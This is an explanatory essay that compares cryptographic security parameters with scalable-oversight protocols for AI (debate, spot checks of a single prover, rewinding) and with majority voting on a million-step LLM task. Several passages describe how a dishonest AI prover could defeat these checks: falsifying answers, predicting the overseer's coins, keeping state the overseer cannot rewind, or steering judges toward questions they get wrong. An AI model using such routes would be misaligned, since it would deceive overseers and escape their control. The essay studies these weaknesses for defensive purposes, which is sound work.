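# Security parameters and negligible error in asymptotic definitions of AI safety

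## What a security parameter does in cryptography

The users of a cryptographic scheme choose a number called the security parameter, usually written λ, which determines how much computation the scheme takes to run and how hard it is to break. For an encryption scheme, λ is roughly the length of the secret key in bits. Cryptographers call a scheme secure if every attacker with feasible computing power has a negligible chance of success, meaning one that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ as λ grows.

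Some AI safety researchers have looked for guarantees of a similar form, in which the probability of a harmful failure is supposed to fall as some resource increases, such as the number of checks on a system's answers or the number of tests before deployment. It is not obvious that any of these resources works as λ does. A cryptographer designs a family of schemes, one for each λ, and can move to a longer key when the old one looks weak. A deployed AI system is a single object, and some of the feared failures could happen only once, because nobody would be able to correct them afterwards. The comparison therefore depends on exactly what the cryptographic definition guarantees, and for which values of λ.

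### The dial and the adversary

A cipher that protects many messages with one short key cannot be perfectly secret. An attacker can try every key, which works almost surely given enough time, or guess a single key, which takes almost no time and works with a tiny but nonzero probability. Katz and Lindell conclude in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* that a workable definition of secrecy must therefore limit the attacker's computing time and allow a small probability of failure.

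The security parameter, λ, governs both concessions. *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* (Boneh and Shoup, 2017) likens it to a dial that trades security against efficiency. The parties fix λ when they deploy the cipher. A larger value protects against attackers with more computing power, but it makes keys longer and encryption slower. The value is public, so the attacker knows it.

Katz and Lindell give an invented example in which the honest parties need 10^6 · λ^2 processor cycles to run a scheme. An attacker who spends 10^8 · λ^4 cycles breaks it with probability at most 2^(-λ/2). On 2 GHz computers with λ = 80, the honest parties take 3.2 seconds, and the attacker works for about three weeks for a chance of at most 2^-40. If everyone switches to 8 GHz computers, the honest parties can double λ to 160 and still take 3.2 seconds. The attacker then needs more than 13 weeks for a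 chance of at most 2^-80. Faster hardware on both sides makes the attacker's position worse because the honest parties' computation grows more slowly with λ than the attacker's does.

Cryptographers measure an attacker's success by comparing it with blind guessing. In a typical test of an encryption scheme, the adversary (an algorithm standing for any attacker) submits two messages of equal length, receives the encryption of one of them, and has to work out which one was encrypted. Boneh and Shoup define the adversary's advantage as the difference between the probability that it answers "1" when the first message was encrypted and the probability that it answers "1" when the second was. An adversary that guesses by coin toss is right half the time and has advantage 0, while one that always tells the messages apart has advantage 1. When blind guessing almost never works, as in forging a signature,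 the probability of success can serve as the advantage.

An adversary's advantage means little unless its computation is limited. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), an old US standard cipher, has a 56-bit key. An adversary that tries all 2^56 keys can tell DES from a random scrambling of the same blocks with an advantage of at least 0.996, and it could do much the same to any cipher with keys that short. The asymptotic definition therefore counts only efficient adversaries, meaning randomized algorithms whose running time stays below some polynomial in λ. It covers all of them, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. Boneh and Shoup warn that this formal notion matches the intuitive one "only very crudely". They informally put a determined attacker's upper limit at 10,000 computers running for ten years, a fixed amount of work that does not depend on λ.

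### Negligible error

A function f is negligible if for every constant c there is a number N such that f(λ) < 1/λ^c for all λ greater than N. The order of the quantifiers matters. The constant c comes first, so N may depend on it. The function 2^-λ is negligible because, for each c, it stays below 1/λ^c once λ is large enough. The function λ^-100 is tiny for any λ above 2, but it is not negligible because it fails the condition at c = 101. A function that equals 1/λ for even λ and 2^-λ for odd λ is not negligible either, because it exceeds 1/λ^2 at every even λ.

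Inverse-polynomial error falls like one over a fixed power of the resources spent. At values of λ that people use, it can be smaller than negligible error. At λ = 40, λ^-10 is about 10^-16, while the negligible function 2^-λ is about 10^-12, nearly ten thousand times larger. The curves cross just before λ = 59, and by λ = 128 the negligible function is much smaller, at 2^-128 compared with 2^-70.

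The practical difference is easier to see in how much λ must increase for each further reduction in error. The table gives the smallest λ at which each error function falls to one in a trillion, and then to one in a quadrillion.

| Error function | Negligible? | λ for error 10^-12 | λ for error 10^-15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^-λ | yes | 40 | 50 |
| 2^-√λ | yes | 1,590 | 2,483 |
| λ^-10 | no | 16 | 32 |
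| λ^-2 | no | 1,000,000 | about 32 million |
| λ^-1 | no | 10^12 | 10^15 |

If the error is 2^-λ, adding ten to λ reduces it about a thousandfold, whatever the starting value. If the error is λ^-1, the same reduction requires a λ a thousand times larger, and correspondingly more resources. The row for λ^-10 shows that a non-negligible error can still be very small if the exponent is high, so low exponents are the main concern.

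Cryptographers chose this particular threshold mainly for a closure property: a negligible function multiplied by any polynomial is still negligible. Suppose a scheme fails with probability f(λ) each time and its users run it p(λ) times, where p is a polynomial that grows no faster than λ^d. The probability that at least one run fails is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, p(λ) · f(λ). Since f is negligible, it eventually falls below 1/λ^(c+d), whatever c is, so the product eventually falls below 1/λ^c. The product is therefore negligible as well. The step from single runs to the sum, known as the union bound, holds even if the failures are correlated. (Driving an error down by repeating a check does depend on how the checks are related.)

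Inverse-polynomial error has no such protection. If each run fails with probability λ^-10, the bound on the total failure probability reaches 1 after λ^10 runs and is then useless. At λ = 128 that takes 2^70 runs, more than most systems will ever perform, whereas at an error of λ^-1 it takes 128. The closure property for negligible error also requires the number of runs to be at most polynomial in λ. If an operator keeps λ fixed and continues to run the system, the bound on total risk rises with each run.

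### Computation and luck

Many protocols have two security parameters. The computational security parameter, often written κ, governs attacks that an adversary can carry out alone with enough processing time, such as searching for a key. Designers usually set it to 128 or 256. The statistical security parameter, often written σ, governs attacks that succeed only by chance. For example, if a cheating party must predict a random 40-bit number that the honest party has not yet picked, it succeeds with probability 2^-40, and a faster computer does not help. Typical values of σ are 40 and 80. In a protocol that uses both parameters, the total chance of a break is at most 2^-σ plus a term that is negligible in κ and depends on the attacker's resources. The second term gives no protection against an attacker with unlimited computing power, but the 2^-σ term still holds.

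Designers can choose a smaller σ because the attacker has to interact with the honest party and gets only one attempt per run. The bound weakens quickly once the attacker can retry in private. A common technique, the Fiat–Shamir transformation, removes the live exchange by computing the honest party's random challenges from a public hash function. A cheater can then try different opening messages offline until one produces a favorable challenge. According to *Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs (Extended Version)*, a cheating probability of ε grows in general to roughly Q^μ · ε, where Q is the number of times the cheater evaluates the hash function and μ is the number of challenges. With a single challenge and ε = 2^-40, the bound reaches 1 after about 2^40 evaluations and no longer guarantees anything. Because ε bounds the chance of success per attempt, using it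 requires knowing who controls the number of attempts.

### Why the asymptotic form is silent about one system

An error function that equals 1 for every λ up to 1,000,000 and 2^-λ after that is negligible. For any c, it satisfies the definition when N is the larger of 1,000,000 and the point after which 2^-λ stays below 1/λ^c. An encryption scheme with this error function would be asymptotically secure, but an attacker could break it with certainty at every key length in ordinary use.

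Katz and Lindell make the same point with a milder example. An adversary that runs for λ^3 minutes breaks their hypothetical scheme with probability 2^40 · 2^-λ. At λ = 40, it is certain to succeed in about six weeks. At λ = 50, it runs for about three months and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, which may still be too high. At λ = 500, it runs for more than two centuries and succeeds with probability 2^-460. The scheme counts as secure in all three cases, but the definition guarantees nothing for values of λ up to N, and it need not specify N.

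Shoup (2004) describes the security parameter λ as "an integer tending to infinity", but a deployed system has one fixed value of λ. A negligible function remains negligible however we change its values at finitely many points, so no fact about one deployed system could confirm or refute a purely asymptotic claim.

Katz and Lindell note in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* that an asymptotic security claim can generally be translated into a bound for any chosen λ, because the proof gives running times and probabilities as explicit functions that a reader can evaluate. A proof that only shows that some sufficiently large λ exists, without indicating how large, does not give a bound for any particular system.

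### Concrete security

Cryptographers had this problem with ciphers in daily use. DES has a 56-bit key and a 64-bit block, and there is no sequence of larger versions over which to take a limit. For this reason, *The Security of the Cipher Block Chaining Message Authentication Code* (Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway, 2000; first version 1994) replaced asymptotics with an "insecurity function" for each finite cipher. The function takes limits on the adversary's resources and returns the greatest probability with which any adversary within those limits can break the cipher. This approach is known as concrete security. In definitions of this style, Katz and Lindell call a scheme (t, ε)-secure if no attacker running for time at most t can break it with probability greater than ε.

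Their main application was a method that banks used widely for proving that a message is genuine. The sender cuts the message into m blocks of l bits, encrypts the first, combines the result with the second block, encrypts again, and so on to the end; the last output is a tag that the receiver can recompute with the shared key. Until then, it had seemed entirely possible that the method was insecure even with an excellent cipher inside. Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway proved that an adversary who sees q tagged messages and computes for time t has an advantage of at most

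Adv_F(q′, t′) + q^2 m^2 / 2^(l-1)

in telling the tags from random strings, and the chance of forging a new tag is larger by at most 2^-l if the tags keep their full length. Here Adv_F is the insecurity function of the cipher itself, q′ equals mq, and t′ is slightly more than t. The first term is computational. The second is statistical and comes from the chaining method, so a better cipher with the same block length would not reduce it.

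The statistical part can be calculated exactly. With 128-bit blocks and an ideal random function in place of the cipher, an adversary who has seen 2^30 messages of 16 kilobytes each has an advantage below 5.4 × 10^-15. With 64-bit blocks, the size that DES uses, the same traffic gives a bound far above 1, which rules nothing out. This reflects a real weakness as well as any looseness in the proof. *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security* (Bellare, 1999) points to a known attack that breaks the method after about 2^(l/2) messages, where l is the block length in bits. For 64-bit blocks, that is about four billion messages. When the best attack nearly matches the proven bound, a user knows fairly well how secure the method is.

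Two features of this work matter for any attempt to copy it. First, Bellare and colleagues insisted on keeping the number of queries q separate from the computing time t. Queries are interactions with the defended system, which can be designed to cap them, while offline computation happens on the attacker's own machines, outside the defender's control. Second, the key length does not appear in the insecurity function. They remarked that everyone asks about this, and answered that the key length matters only through its effect on what an adversary can achieve. Concrete security therefore does not need a security parameter, provided one has a bound for the system at hand.

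The bound still depends on Adv_F, whose value for a real cipher is an estimate based on what cryptanalysts have and have not managed to do. Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway called such values necessarily conjectural. Their theorem justifies confidence in the larger construction only to the extent that the cipher deserves it. Katz and Lindell also caution that a concrete bound for an attacker who runs for five years does not specify what hardware the attacker has or whether it gets faster, and implies nothing about an attacker who runs for ten.

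The reasons for doing this extra work are partly practical. Bellare observed that practitioners need to know how many cycles of attack a scheme withstands and how many bits to choose, which "polynomial" and "negligible" capture only loosely. Theorists can reply that the numbers are in their proofs. Bellare agreed, but thought this reply hid the value of improving them. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) compared caring only about polynomial-time results to caring only whether a problem has a polynomial-time algorithm and ignoring how fast the algorithm is. The paper also showed that two definitions of secure encryption that are equivalent up to polynomial factors differ in strength, and that no cleverer proof could close the gap. Users have to make up for losses of this kind by choosing a stronger cipher. If a proof guarantees only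 that a scheme is at most 2^30 times easier to break than its cipher, a user who wants a failure probability of 2^-60 has to start from a cipher that fails with probability 2^-90.

### Completeness and soundness

The AI proposals that rely most directly on this theory borrow from interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. Completeness means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted with high probability. Soundness means that no prover strategy can get a false claim accepted except with a small probability, called the soundness error. For example, suppose a prover claims to a color-blind verifier that two balls differ in color. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colors differ, the prover always answers correctly. If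 the balls are identical, the prover can only guess, so the soundness error is one half. The test requires a fair coin and a prover who cannot see the result of the toss. In the AI setting, the verifier is a human or a weaker system, called the overseer, and the prover is a more capable AI.

### Four questions for a proposed dial

We can ask four questions about a quantity meant to serve as λ in a definition of safe AI, and compare each answer with the one for encryption.

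1. Who sets the dial? In encryption the defender does, before the attack begins, and the attacker cannot turn it back down. A quantity that rises because AI systems become more capable, or that the system under examination can influence, is not a security parameter in this sense, even if a theorem has it tending to infinity.

2. What does turning it cost the defender, and what does it cost the adversary? The invented scheme above shows the favorable pattern, in which the defender's work grows like λ^2 while the attacker's grows like λ^4 and buys an ever smaller chance. If both sides' costs rise in step, a larger λ may gain nothing. If the defender pays in hours of expert human judgment, even modest values may be too expensive.

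3. How fast does error fall? It may fall exponentially, or like one over a small power of the resources. It may also fall for a while and then stop at a floor, or fall at a rate that nobody has established. For a single system the actual number at the chosen setting matters more than the label, so an explicit bound is worth more than a limit.

4. What does the probability range over? In encryption it ranges over coin tosses: the defender draws the key at random, and the bound then holds for the worst attacker within the budget. The defender knows the odds because the defender made the random choice. A failure rate over test cases drawn from some distribution is a different quantity, and it can change when the cases change or when an adversary selects them. A probability that an expert assigns to a single unrepeatable event is different again, since no one tossed a coin.

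## Repeated checks by the overseer

In the test with the two balls, a prover who lies about the colors passes one round with probability one half and forty rounds with probability 2^-40. The verifier chooses the number of rounds, and each extra round takes the same small effort and halves the liar's chance of passing. Researchers would like to check the output of a capable AI model in the same way. The main obstacle is that the claims they care about, such as whether a contract protects the client, depend on human judgment.

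Theorists model human judgment as an oracle, which anyone can query but nobody can inspect. A theorem about interactive proofs states that a fast verifier can check any computation that uses a polynomial amount of memory (the class PSPACE) with the help of one untrusted prover. The theorem is false if computations can query an arbitrary oracle. Its proof rewrites the computation as a polynomial, which the verifier tests at random points. A person can judge whether a clause is fair, but has no answer to give at the intermediate points this method uses.

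### Two competing provers

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way around this. Two AI systems defend opposite answers and the overseer decides which one won. With two competing provers, a fast verifier can again decide everything in PSPACE, even with an oracle. In the original model, both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real system has. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore sought protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomial work.

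In their definition, debater A argues for "yes", debater B argues for "no", and a verifier V makes at most q queries to the oracle. The definition fixes two constants, c and s, with 1 ≥ c > 1/2 > s ≥ 0.

- Completeness: if the true answer is yes and A follows the protocol, V outputs yes with probability at least c, whatever B does.
- Soundness: if the true answer is no and B follows the protocol, V outputs yes with probability at most s, whatever A does.

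The dishonest debater may use unlimited computation. The debate is doubly efficient if the honest debaters run in polynomial time and V does far less work than they do, ideally making only a constant number of queries. Soundness is weaker here than in an ordinary interactive proof because it assumes that the dishonest debater faces an honest opponent.

If people always give the same answer to the same question, a simple protocol achieves c = 1 and s = 0. A writes out every step of the computation, B names one step as wrong, and V checks only that step, asking a human at most one question. The error probability is already zero, so the protocol has no adjustable parameter for reducing it.

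Real judges vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat each human answer as an independent random draw. In their example, A reviews studies on caffeine and learning and estimates that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in one of them. If B disputes the estimate, V puts the question to raters and compares their votes with the estimate. The result requires that small shifts in people's answers not cause a large shift in the outcome. Formally, if the probability of each answer moves by at most δ, the probability of a final "yes" must move by less than Kδ for some constant K. V then needs on the order of K^2 queries, and the protocol achieves c = 3/5 and s = 2/5.

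An error of 2/5 is too high to rely on in a single debate, but V can repeat the debate and take the majority outcome. The soundness bound holds against every strategy, including one that adapts to earlier runs, so a dishonest debater cannot make its wins cluster. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random variables, the majority of n runs is wrong with probability at most e^(-n/50). About 1,400 runs bring this below 10^-12, and 350 more reduce it another thousandfold. The error falls exponentially while the computation grows linearly, as with a good security parameter.

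The problem is the number of human answers each run requires. The published protocol has V draw 192 · d^2 · log 100 samples of the disputed judgment, where d is 150 · K rounded up. For K = 1 that is about 20 million human answers, and 1,400 runs could take 28 billion. The computer-checked version of the theorem uses different constants. A designer could surely reduce these numbers, but a reader couldn't infer that they are this large from the asymptotic statement "order of K^2 queries".

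Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, studied how little the overseer has to read. They count the bits that V inspects in the debate transcript and the input, and assume a deterministic verifier and debaters with unlimited computing power. If a circuit with m logic gates computes the answer, V needs to read at most log2(m) + 3 bits, which is about 23 bits for a million gates and 63 for 10^18. One debater writes down the value of every gate, the other gives the address of a faulty one, and V reads the address and three gate values. The problems that debate can decide when V reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the input length, are exactly those in a slightly enlarged version of PSPACE. For a million-bit input, they put the number of queries at around 20.

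Not all of these are questions to a person, and the paper leaves the burden of queries about human values as an open problem. For judgments that never vary, the 2023 protocol already needs only one query. Reading more bits does not make the outcome safer. Allowing V to be wrong a third of the time lowers the proven minimum for a million-bit input only from about 20 bits to about 17, so accepting more error would save little reading.

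Repeated checks still require one debater to be honest and able to find the flaw with a reasonable amount of computation. A later variant, prover-estimator debate, addresses the second requirement. If both systems are disposed to leave a flaw unmentioned, repeating the check will not reveal it.

### One prover and random spot checks

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the second debater. The overseer faces a single untrusted prover and checks a random sample of the human judgments that the prover's answer depends on.

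This cannot work for every computation. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no proof system can verify, with little work, arbitrary computations that query a random oracle, even if the system is interactive and only has to resist efficient cheaters. For example, a procedure might put a million yes-or-no questions to people and report whether the number of yeses is odd. A prover who falsifies one answer reverses the result. An overseer who rechecks 3,000 answers at random finds the false one with probability 0.3 percent, and one who rechecks all but a single answer still misses it one time in a million. In a debate, the opponent would point to the false answer.

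Chen and colleagues therefore consider only robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. (If later questions depend on earlier answers, the definition includes the effect of each change on those questions.) A prover who wants to defend a wrong output must falsify more than a fraction ε of the answers. If the answers are fixed in advance, k random checks all miss the false ones with probability at most (1 - ε)^k. For ε = 0.01, reducing this bound to 2^-40 takes 2,759 checks, whether the computation uses a hundred thousand answers or a billion.

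It is unclear how many real tasks are robust. Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivated debate with contracts in which a misplaced comma cost millions. Chen and colleagues also use the example of contracts, but a procedure that approves a contract only if every passage is sound is not robust, since one false answer can turn a rejection into an approval. Chen and colleagues reply that human judgment is error-prone anyway, so an output that depends on a few answers means little. They also suggest adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

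Redundancy helps if only a few questions are critical and people answer those many times, but not if every question is critical. With three people on each of the million questions in the parity example, a cheater has to change two answers out of three million, a smaller fraction than the one in a million needed when one person answers each question. Chen and colleagues list a proper theory of redundancy among their open problems.

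Their basic protocol covers computations whose questions can all be written down in advance. It has three steps.

1. The prover runs the whole computation and records every question and answer. It then convinces the overseer, through an interactive proof that reads only a few entries, that the record is close to one that leads to the claimed output. At the end of this step, the overseer knows which entries it needs.
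2. The prover sends those entries, and the overseer puts each question to the oracle and compares the answers.
3. The prover shows that these are the questions the computation would really have asked. No human judgment goes into generating them, so an ordinary interactive proof suffices.

The third step guards against a prover that substitutes easy questions whose true answers support its claim. If the claimed output is false, robustness guarantees that the true record is far from every record that would support that output, and a cheating prover that sends any false entry must pass the second and third steps. The overseer chooses a soundness parameter σ and runs each of the two interactive proofs with error 2^-(σ+2), which keeps the total error below 2^-σ.

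Both interactive proofs start with a constant error, which parallel repetition reduces. The overseer runs about σ copies with independent coins and accepts only if every copy accepts. A single prover who sees all the copies gains nothing from coordinating its answers. The overseer can require every copy to accept because an honest prover always passes. The debate with variable judges needs a majority vote instead, because its honest side can lose. With an error of one half per copy, 40 copies reduce the error to 2^-40, while the debate needs about 1,400 repetitions to reach a similar error.

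The number of oracle queries is proportional to σ/ε. Ignoring constant factors, σ = 40 and ε = 0.01 require 4,000 queries and give an error of about 10^-12. Increasing σ by 10 adds 1,000 queries and reduces the error about a thousandfold. If later questions depend on earlier answers through d levels, the number of queries rises by roughly another factor of d, because the overseer has to verify each level in turn.

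The overseer's computing time is also proportional to σ, but unlike the human workload, which stays constant, it grows with the size of the task. One term grows like σ · ε · ℓ · D, where ℓ is the number of oracle queries in the full computation and D is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps. With a million queries, a depth of 100 and the same σ and ε, this term is 40 million steps before further factors.

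### Where a computational λ comes in

The guarantee so far is statistical in the cryptographic sense, meaning it holds against a prover with unlimited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give two protocols that hold only against polynomial-time provers and require a computational security parameter λ.

One protocol avoids the large ℓ · D term by making the prover commit to its record. The prover compresses all its questions and answers into a short fingerprint with a hash tree, sends the fingerprint, and proves that it knows a matching record that leads to the claimed output. After that, the overseer picks about 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and checks them against the oracle. A prover with enough computing power could find two different records with the same fingerprint and decide which to reveal after seeing the overseer's choice. The parameter λ sets how hard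 that is. The theorem guarantees an error of at most 1/2, mostly because this many checks can still miss the false answers with probability up to 1/e^2. More checks would shrink that probability exponentially, but they wouldn't reduce the part of the error that depends on λ.

The other protocol drops the robustness assumption and instead assumes that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to polynomials that encode its questions and answers, and the overseer tests them at one random point with a single oracle query. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so one test nearly always exposes a lie. The protocol suits a database, which a standard encoding can turn into such a polynomial, but not human judges, who cannot answer queries at the extra points the encoding adds.

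The distinction between σ and λ matters more here than in most cryptography, because the prover is an AI system that may be good at breaking ciphers. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) cites recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a common assumption about the hardness of logical puzzles. If they are correct, they also lead to a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography. The protocols of Chen and colleagues are based on hash functions and lattice problems instead, but anyone who relies on λ still has to estimate what the prover can compute.

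Guan and colleagues replace the commitment with control over the prover's machine. The overseer saves a snapshot of the model's state, asks about one entry, restores the snapshot and asks about another. The model cannot adapt its second answer to the first question, because restoring the snapshot erases its memory of that question. With about 1/ε oracle queries, the error is at most 1/3 even against a prover with unlimited computing power. They also ran the protocol at an error of 2^-40 on circuits with up to 2^26 oracle queries, using a simple classifier of handwritten digits as the oracle. The overseer made a median of about 76 queries. By the spot-check formula, so few checks suffice only if a false output requires roughly 30 percent of the answers to be wrong, which suggests that the test circuits tolerated a far larger share of wrong answers than ε = 0.01. The guarantee fails if the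 model can write to any storage that the overseer does not rewind.

Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, let the prover attach a short proof to its output and update the proof as the computation continues. A secret key hides from the prover which answers the overseer will check. The overseer makes on the order of λ/ε queries, and the error is negligible in λ against efficient provers. Their second construction needs neither robustness nor queries during verification, because the oracle digitally signs each answer and a cheater would have to forge a signature. The benefit is limited when the oracle is human judgment, because people have to answer every query the computation makes and sign each answer, and a signature only proves who gave an answer.

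| Protocol | Assumption about the task | Cheating prover | Soundness error | Order of oracle queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, questions fixed in advance | ε-robust | unlimited | 2^-σ | σ/ε |
| Same, d levels of questions | ε-robust | unlimited | 2^-σ | σd/ε |
| Same, hash tree | ε-robust | polynomial-time | 1/2 | 1/ε |
| Same, polynomial oracle | low-degree oracle | polynomial-time | negligible in λ | 1 |
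| Guan and colleagues | ε-robust | unlimited, but fully rewound | 1/3 | 1/ε |
| Goldwasser and Kalai, secret key | ε-robust | polynomial-time | negligible in λ | λ/ε |
| Same, signed answers | signed oracle | polynomial-time | negligible in λ | 0 |

### What the bound covers

In the statistical protocols, σ is a nearly ideal adjustable parameter. The overseer sets it before the run, and the prover cannot lower it. Each unit increase in σ adds a fixed amount of work for the overseer, and a cheating prover cannot improve its odds with more computation. The error 2^-σ is negligible in σ and, unlike the error of a cipher, does not depend on a conjecture about what attackers can compute.

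The probability ranges over the overseer's own coin tosses. The theorem holds for every false claim and every prover strategy, so the bound applies whether or not the case resembles earlier ones, and even if the AI system chose it to be difficult. For the same reason, the bound applies to a single run, so an overseer who faces one irreversible decision can use the figure of 10^-12 directly. If the overseer makes a million decisions at σ = 40, the union bound gives a total error of about one in a million. The coins must stay secret until the overseer uses them, because a model that could read or predict them could falsify answers without being caught.

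However, the theorem bounds only the chance that the overseer accepts an output different from what a given procedure would produce with the given oracle. The overseer needs a complete description of that procedure. Chen and colleagues leave open the case in which nobody can write one, as may happen when an AI system does a task that people do not know how to do. The theorem also does not establish that the procedure's output is safe to act on, however large σ is.

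### Systematic errors in human judgment

The theorem also treats the oracle's answers as correct by definition. Robustness partly protects against mistaken judges. If their errors affect at most a fraction ε of the answers in the computation, the output is the same as it would be with perfect judges, but beyond that fraction this is no longer guaranteed. Suppose ε = 0.01 and the judges are consistently wrong on 2 percent of the questions. Those errors may reverse the output, and the overseer would then accept the wrong result every time, whether σ is 40 or 400. Asking the same judges again produces the same mistakes, and asking different ones helps only if they do not share those mistakes.

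There is reason to expect such errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues write in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in oversight protocols. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research contains many tasks without clear criteria, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed oracles that err on some subset of questions as an open problem.

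*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a partial remedy for systematic human errors in debate. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. The debater attacking a claim may change the human answers to any set of questions up to that fraction. With debaters of unlimited ability, the defender can win only if some argument for the claim holds up under every such change.

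The weak point is that the "fraction" of questions judges get wrong depends on which questions are counted. Judges may err on 1 percent of the questions people ordinarily face, but Irving notes that debaters might steer a debate toward strange questions that fall almost entirely within that 1 percent. Using a single prover does not avoid this problem. The overseer fixes the procedure, but if the AI system wrote the contract under review, it also determined which passages the judges have to assess. So ε must bound the judges' error rate on those passages, and the overseer's coin tosses do not control that rate.

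In the discussion under the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many important questions have no known answers. Dai also pointed out that the answers relevant to one dispute may be a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so the attacker could overwrite every one of them and stay within the limit. One suggestion in reply was to have larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample of questions, which gives some information about ε if the distribution of questions is known. Another was to raise ε until the protocol no longer does useful work, and then lower it slightly. The second method finds the largest error rate the task can tolerate, which may be well below the judges' actual error rate.

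## Votes among samples of a model

Asking the same judges again repeats their mistakes, but a language model's answers are deliberately randomized, so an operator can ask it one question many times and keep the most common answer. The chance of a wrong result falls exponentially with the number of votes if the wrong answers are random slips, but rises with more votes if the model is consistently mistaken about the question.

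### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the shortest solution takes 2^20 - 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and all of them had to be right. In earlier tests, language models that wrote out the whole solution by themselves usually succeeded with five or six disks and failed almost completely beyond that.

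The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, after a pilot on random steps showed that it would be the cheapest proprietary model for the job. Each move was a separate request. The prompt gave the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the new position, both of which went into the next prompt. The strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that leaves that disk in place, so every step has one right answer.

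For each step, the system collected answers until one led every other by k = 3 votes. Two answers counted as the same only if both the move and the new position matched exactly. The system discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (short chunks of text), because both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. It completed all 1,048,575 steps without an error.

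A short computer program can also solve the puzzle, so the result matters only as evidence about error correction. The prompt supplied the plan, so the experiment tested whether a model can carry out clear instructions and did not test planning.

### How the lead controls the error

Suppose each answer is right with probability p > 1/2, independently of the others. Suppose also that all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. It contains j wrong votes and j + k right ones, so its probability is p^(j+k) · (1-p)^j. If we swap right and wrong throughout, we get a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^j · (1-p)^(j+k). This is smaller by a factor of ((1-p)/p)^k, whatever j is. Since every winning sequence has a mirror image of this kind, the odds of a wrong decision are ((1-p)/p)^k to 1. When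 this number is small, it is also approximately the probability of error on each step. The probability that all s steps are right is

(1 + ((1-p)/p)^k)^(-s).

The table applies these formulas to a model that is right 99 percent of the time on each of the 1,048,575 steps.

| Lead k | Error per step | Chance of a flawless run | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-2 | practically zero | 1.0 |
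| 2 | 1.0 × 10^-4 | below 10^-46 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 × 10^-6 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1.0 × 10^-8 | 98.9% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10^-10 | 99.99% | 5.1 |

Going from k = 3 to k = 4 takes about one more vote per step and raises the chance of a flawless run from one in three to 99 percent. Each increase of k by one allows a task 99 times as long at the same overall risk, so the required k grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. A task of a trillion steps would need k = 7 for the same 99 percent chance. GPT-4.1-mini had a lower error rate than this example, on the order of one in a thousand for answers of normal length. At exactly one in a thousand, k = 3 gives a 99.9 percent chance of a flawless run.

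Under these assumptions, k works much like the statistical parameter σ in the overseer's spot checks. The operator sets it, each unit adds about the same amount of work, and each unit divides the error by a constant. However, the randomness comes from the model's sampling instead of the overseer's coins. The voting formula also requires the model to be right more than half the time on every step, whereas parallel repetition of a proof limits the error for every strategy a prover might use.

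### When the samples share a mistake

For a fixed prompt, separate samples of a model are independent draws, but the chance p that a sample is right differs from one prompt to the next. Hoeffding's inequality, which guarantees that the majority of repeated debates is reliable, does the same for votes only when p is above one half. When p is below one half, the chance that the majority is right shrinks exponentially with the number of votes, as Aksu shows in *Odds Law* (2026). With several possible answers, the right one needs only more votes than any other, even if that is less than half. As the number of votes grows, accuracy therefore approaches the fraction of questions on which the model's most common answer is right, as *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out.

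Suppose the model favors the same wrong answer on one step in 100,000, and these steps occur at random. A run of 1,048,575 steps contains about ten of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 3 in 100,000. Increasing k doesn't improve this chance. For a 99 percent chance of a flawless run, such steps would have to be rarer than about one in 100 million. Engineers use the term "common-cause error" for an error that several checks share.

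The pilot experiment could not have ruled out a problem of this size. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found no step on which it was wrong both times. If one step in 100,000 were bad, a sample of 10,000 would contain no bad step about nine times in ten. The full run is much stronger evidence, since a single bad step would probably have made it fail.

One step, 10,241, came close to a wrong result and took 18 votes, far more than any other. In the published samples of the two wrong candidates, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. The top disk was actually disk 2, so the move was illegal. Both wrong candidates made the same move but wrote the new position differently, so the exact-match rule split their votes. The right answer eventually won, and extra samples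 confirmed its lead.

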